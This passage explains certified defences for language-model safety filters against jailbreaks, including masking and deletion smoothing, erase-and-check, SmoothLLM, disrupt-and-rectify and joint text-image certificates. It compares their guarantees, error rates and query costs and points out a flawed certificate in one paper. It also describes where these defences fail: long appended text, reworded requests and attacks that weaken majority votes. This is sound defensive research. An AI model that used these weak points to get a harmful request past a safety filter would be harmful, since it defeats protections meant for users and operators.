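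3. These copies are the same for both texts, so their votes stay the same. At worst, all the other votes switch to a rival, and the leading label's share p_A falls by 1 − ρ. The label keeps its majority as long as p_A − (1 − ρ) > ½.

With a unanimous vote, the condition is simply ρ > ½. The table shows the limits for a text of 100 tokens.

| Tokens shown in each copy | Most replaced tokens that a unanimous vote can certify |
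|---|---|
| 1 | 49 |
| 2 | 29 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 6 |
| 20 | 3 |
| 50 | 0 |

Showing the model fewer tokens gives a larger certificate if the vote stays unanimous, but two words out of a hundred are rarely enough to convey the meaning of a text. If the model is shown ten of the hundred tokens and 95% of the votes agree, the certificate covers at most five replaced tokens.

Masking compares the original and altered texts position by position, so it works badly when an attacker inserts a word. Adding "well" before "the plot is thin" moves every word by one place, so all the positions differ. RS-Del, which Huang and colleagues published in 2023, deletes random words and closes the gaps, so the remaining words' original positions are lost. Its perturbation set contains every text within a given edit distance of the original, where edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions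 and replacements that turns one text into the other. CERT-ED applies the same idea to text classification. Text-CRS uses a separate kind of noise for each of four operations: synonym substitution, word reordering, insertion and deletion.

The calculation for deleted words resembles the one for deleted links in a graph. Suppose the noise deletes each word with probability 0.9, and one label gets 99% of the votes.

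- If the attacker inserts r words, the noise removes all of them from 0.9^r of the copies. Those copies have the same distribution as copies of the original, so the label keeps at least 0.99 × 0.9^r of the votes. That is a majority for up to 6 insertions.
- If the attacker replaces r words, the label keeps at least 0.99 − (1 − 0.9^r), which also allows 6.
- If the attacker deletes r words, every copy of the attacked text is also a possible copy of the original. The guarantee then covers up to 37 deletions.

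As with false links in a graph, an operator whose text may already contain inserted words needs the figure for deletions. If 99% of the received text's copies get the same label, the original had that label too, unless the attacker inserted more than 37 words. However, the classifier has to reach that 99% agreement from only a tenth of the text.

### Why a long insertion escapes a majority vote

In the masking certificate, every copy shows at least one token, so ρ cannot exceed 1 − r/n. An attacker who controls half of the tokens can therefore defeat the certificate, however few tokens the defender shows.

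Deletion has a similar problem. For a majority vote to survive 100 inserted tokens, the noise has to remove all of them from more than half of the copies. It must therefore delete each token with a probability above 99.3%, which leaves about one token in 145. At that rate, it would delete every token of a 20-token request in 87% of the copies, leaving the classifier with empty input.

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Many jailbreaks add long text to the request, and *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal et al., 2023) points out that the added text can be longer than the request itself. The attacker also has no need to hide the change from human readers, so limits based on synonyms or small edits don't describe these attacks.

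### Erasing tokens until only the request is left

A safety filter labels each prompt as harmful or safe before the language model answers it. An attacker wants a harmful prompt to look safe and has little reason to do the opposite, so the defender can reject a prompt even when the filter flags far fewer than half of its altered versions. In the erase-and-check method of Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, a single flag is enough to reject the prompt. The method runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens.

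If the attacker appended at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. A deterministic filter that flags the original request will therefore flag that version, whatever the attacker added, and the proof needs no sampling.

The certified accuracy on harmful requests equals the filter's accuracy on the same requests without an attack. On AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, it was 92% for a filter made by prompting the language model Llama 2 and 100% for DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task. The 100% figure comes from 120 requests, so it is also consistent with a true rate of 98%.

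These figures don't depend on d, and a filter that flagged everything would also score 100%. Checking more shortened versions makes the filter more likely to reject safe prompts, because each version is another chance of a false alarm. For example, erasing the end of the harmless prompt "How do I kill a Python process?" can leave "How do I kill a Python", which a filter might flag. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of fragments independently, it would reject 2% of safe prompts with 20 erasures and 55% with 800. With up to 20 erasures from the end, the Llama 2 filter accepted 97% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT filter accepted 98%.

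The method can also cover text inserted elsewhere, but the number of versions to check grows quickly. Finding one inserted block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in a 50-token prompt takes about 800 checks, and finding up to six scattered tokens takes about 18 million. On the prompts that Kumar and colleagues tested, DistilBERT took 0.30 seconds for a single block of up to 30 tokens and 28 seconds for six scattered tokens.

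Erase-and-check gives no guarantee against an attacker who rewords the request, because erasing parts of the reworded prompt does not restore the original. Kumar and colleagues also tested faster versions, which lose the guarantee. One version checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts and detected more than 90% of the prompts produced by one known attack.

### Smoothing with a very low threshold

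In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) certify safety filters against replaced tokens. They add random noise to copies of the prompt, repair each copy with a text diffusion model, and ask a language model whether the result is harmful. The smoothed filter flags the prompt if more than 0.0046% of the copies, or about one in 22,000, are judged harmful. They chose this threshold by testing harmless prompts.

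They describe the worst case as a knapsack problem. Each possible noisy text is an item. Its weight is its probability when the noise starts from the original prompt, and its value is its probability when the noise starts from the attacked one. The worst filter consistent with the votes corresponds to the selection of items with total weight p_A, the measured share of harmful verdicts, and the lowest possible total value. If the filter can give scores between 0 and 1, items can be split, and the solution is to take them in order of value per unit of weight, lowest first. This is the ranking argument behind the Gaussian certificate, applied to a finite list.

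A filter that outputs only yes or no cannot split an item, which may give a slightly better bound. Computing that bound can take exponential time, so all the reported certificates use the fractional version. Chen and colleagues also group noisy texts that have the same ratio of value to weight, as Bojchevski and colleagues did with noisy graphs.

If masking noise hides each token with probability β, it hides all d replaced tokens in β^d of the copies, so the share of harmful verdicts stays at or above p_A − (1 − β^d). With β = 0.1 and a nearly unanimous vote, the guaranteed share is about 0.01% after four replacements, which is above the threshold, and at most 0.001% after five, which is below it. This noise can therefore certify at most four replacements, and with a majority vote it could not certify even one.

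The table gives the average number of certified replacements for 50 AdvBench requests.

| Model used as the filter | Hiding tokens | Replacing tokens at random |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

A certificate for two tokens is close to the estimated limit for these requests. Chen and colleagues marked the words that make each request harmful, and estimated that a correct filter could be certified for only 2.12 replacements on average. With more replacements, an attacker can remove the harmful meaning, and the filter should then change its answer. The gap was wider when they made the texts longer by repeating each request five times. The estimated limit rose to 14.60 replacements, while the best certificate in that test reached 6.84.

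The results depend heavily on the threshold. Across six of the configurations, the average for masking fell from 1.64 tokens to 0.89 when the threshold rose to 1%, and to zero when it rose to 10%. With β = 0.1, a single replaced token stays visible in 90% of the copies, so a filter with a high threshold cannot tolerate any replacements.

For attacks at the end of a prompt, Chen and colleagues left the first ten tokens unchanged and applied noise to the rest of the request and a block of padding. With β = 0.25, Llama-3-8B had an average certificate of 6.57 replacements using masks and 6.41 using random tokens. The formula for masking allows at most seven at this setting, so the 6.57 mostly reflects the noise level and the threshold. With β = 1, the certified number is infinite because the filter's input no longer contains anything the attacker can change.

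These certificates hold for every attack that replaces up to the stated number of tokens, with 99% confidence for each prompt. They do not cover insertions or deletions, so the padded test shows only that the filter withstands six replacements within a block of fixed length, not that it withstands six appended tokens.

### An error in a masking certificate

The input to a chatbot also contains parts that the user can't change, such as the operator's instructions. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) always show these parts and hide random tokens only in the user's text. They call this stratified ablation and train the model to recognise harmful requests from the remaining tokens. They report an average certificate of 14.6 replaced tokens with 70% of the user's tokens visible.

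That figure does not follow from their proof. The proof shows that the winning label's lead must exceed 2(1 − ρ), which agrees with the masking calculation above. The theorem and the algorithm instead require a lead of more than 1 − 2ρ, which is lower by one. With 70% of the tokens visible, a replaced token appears in 70% of the copies. This gives ρ = 0.3, so the lead would have to exceed 1.4. Even a unanimous vote has a lead of only 1, so the method certifies no replaced tokens at this setting. The mistaken formula would itself certify at most seven replaced tokens with the stated 100,000 copies.

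The correct formula would allow one replaced token with 30% of the text visible, and more only if the model could work with much less text visible. The remaining evidence for the defence comes from tests against known attacks. Cheng and colleagues report that the defence cut the success rate of one strong attack on Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. Their paper's text and tables disagree on several other figures. For example, SmoothLLM's certified accuracy for one changed token is 37.8% in the text and 72.1% in the table.

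### Certifying text and images together

Some models read text and images together, and the combination can be harmful even when neither part is harmful alone. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) add random token changes to the text and Gaussian noise to the image. Their theorem gives a single certificate that covers every attack that changes up to d tokens and moves the image by an L2 distance of up to ε.

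Separate certificates would not cover the combined attack, just as they would not cover a photograph that is both rotated and brightened. Suppose the noise hides a particular word in 80% of the copies, the image noise has σ = 0.5, and the filter flags 95% of the copies.

- If the attacker replaces only that word, the flagged share stays at or above 75%, which is still a majority.
- If the attacker changes only the image, the majority holds up to a distance of 0.82.
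- If the attacker does both, the 20% of copies that show the new word may all be lost. Among the other 80%, the image change must leave more than 62.5% flagged to keep an overall majority. This holds only up to a distance of 0.61.

The certificate therefore covers an image change of 0.7 on its own, but not together with the new word. The joint theorem accounts for this trade-off exactly and makes no assumption about how the attacker found the changes. It covers only token changes that the text noise can certify, so long insertions remain a problem. Delattre, Wu and colleagues also tried showing the model random parts of the text and image, chosen independently. This method certified none of the memes that are hateful only when text and image are combined.

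### Guarantees that depend on how attacks behave

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses the observation that jailbreaks often stop working when a few characters change. The method makes several copies of a prompt, changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and collects the language model's answers. A judge, which may be another model or a simple program, decides whether each answer is a successful jailbreak. SmoothLLM then returns an answer that agrees with the majority verdict.

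The certificate assumes that the attacker's text is "k-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak always fails once at least k of its characters change. The defender can then calculate the probability that random changes will alter at least k of those characters, and the probability that a majority of the copies will be harmless. These calculations are sound, but nobody has proved the assumption for all attacks, and an attacker could look for text that violates it.

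Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, using two known attacks. The attacks' success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but it did not drop to zero. One fitted curve levels off at 1.3% and another at 4.3%. They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that the jailbreak still works on at most a fraction ε of the copies with k or more changed characters.

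For example, suppose an attacker wrote 100 of a prompt's 240 characters, and the defence changes 24 of the 240 at random in each copy. In 86% of copies, at least eight changes fall in the attacker's text. If ε is 5%, each copy has at least an 82% chance (0.95 × 0.86) of being harmless. The chance that at least half of ten copies are harmless is then 99.6%.

This last figure is only as reliable as the value of ε. If a new attack survived half of such changes, the guaranteed probability for each copy would be 43%, and the vote would offer no useful protection. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also estimate ε from success rates over many prompts, but define it for a single prompt. An average of 5% could mean that every attack survives 5% of the changes, or that one attack in 20 survives them all. In the second case, voting would never stop that one attack, and the defence would succeed about 95% of the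 time instead of 99.6%.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a repair step. They randomly disrupt characters and words in copies of the prompt, then correct, paraphrase, translate or summarise each copy so that the model receives normal text. They prove that if each copy leads to a refusal with a probability of at least 0.89, then at least half of ten copies will produce refusals with 95% probability. The theorem does not prove that the refusal probability for each copy reaches 0.89, which depends on the attack.

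Lin, Niu and colleagues try to connect that probability to the amount of disruption by assuming that refusals rise at least in proportion to the disruption. They call the rate of increase a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant only limits how fast refusals can rise and does not guarantee that they rise at all. The evidence that the defence works is therefore experimental. The table gives their results for Vicuna-7B against PAIR, an automated attack, which targeted the undefended model in the second column and the defended model in the third.

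| Defence | Attack success, undefended target | Attack success, defended target | Accuracy on harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | – | 38.1% |
| Erase-and-check | 6% | 12% | 19.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 52% | 60% | 19.8% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 20% | 22% | 36.7% |

Erase-and-check stopped the most attacks but halved the model's accuracy on harmless instructions, a much greater loss than one would expect from Kumar and colleagues' tests on safe prompts. Disrupt-and-rectify kept nearly all of the accuracy. Erase-and-check's certificate does not cover PAIR, because PAIR can reword a request. The success rates for all three defences were measured against only one attack.

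A low success rate may also mean that the attack handled randomness poorly. Chen and colleagues found that randomised defences resisted more than 60% of attacks that added 20 tokens, although they expected the true robustness to be low. An addition of that length can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, so a filter should not give the same answer for every possible addition. Chen and colleagues conclude that randomness can prevent an attack from finding adversarial prompts that exist.

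### What a certificate means for an open-ended answer

Long answers from a language model are rarely identical, so a vote over complete answers would seldom produce a winner. All of these methods therefore smooth a yes-or-no judgement, about the prompt in erase-and-check and about the answers in SmoothLLM.

Chen and colleagues explain how a certificate for answers could work. The language model answers a noisy copy of the prompt, and a judge labels the answer safe or unsafe. The smoothing proof holds for any base classifier, so it also applies to the model and judge combined. A certificate might guarantee that, under every permitted attack, a single answer to a noisy copy of the prompt will be judged safe at least 90% of the time. The answer could still be harmful the rest of the time. Chen and colleagues expect such certificates to be hard to obtain in practice, and they certify only prompt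 filters.

The judge's errors carry over into the guarantee. A judge that only checks for stock phrases of refusal would classify as safe an answer that apologises and then gives dangerous instructions. The guarantee also does not cover usefulness, so a model that refused every request would have a perfect safety certificate.

The system must also return one of the answers counted in the vote. SmoothLLM returns one of the answers that the judge examined. Disrupt-and-rectify does the same when it refuses, but when most copies lead to acceptance, it generates a new answer to the original prompt. That prompt still contains the attacker's text, which the repair step may have removed from the copies, so a vote to accept the repaired copies does not show that the final answer is safe.

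### The cost in queries

The methods differ greatly in how many times they run a model per prompt. The filters can be much smaller than the language model they protect, while SmoothLLM and disrupt-and-rectify must run the language model itself.

| Method | Model runs per prompt | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check, up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 | Filter |
| Erase-and-check, one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in a 50-token prompt | about 800 | Filter |
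| Disrupt-and-rectify | 10, plus the repair step | Language model |
| Low-threshold smoothing, to certify | 1,000,000 | Text repair and filter |

Disrupt-and-rectify took 7.7 seconds with ten copies, compared with 0.7 seconds for one. Lin and colleagues also offer a two-copy version, which took 1.6 seconds and performed almost as well against one known attack. But two copies are too few for their theorem to guarantee a 95% success rate, even if every copy leads to a refusal.

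Chen and colleagues took about two weeks on eight H800 processors to compute all their certificates, with 50 prompts per configuration. Using 100,000 copies instead of a million left the average certificates unchanged, and using 10,000 lowered the average for masking from 1.64 tokens to 1.39. The low threshold also means that ordinary use requires a lot of computation. To show with 99% confidence that the share of harmful verdicts is below one in 22,000, an operator needs about 100,000 copies with no harmful verdicts. A chatbot would have to run this check on every harmless prompt before answering.
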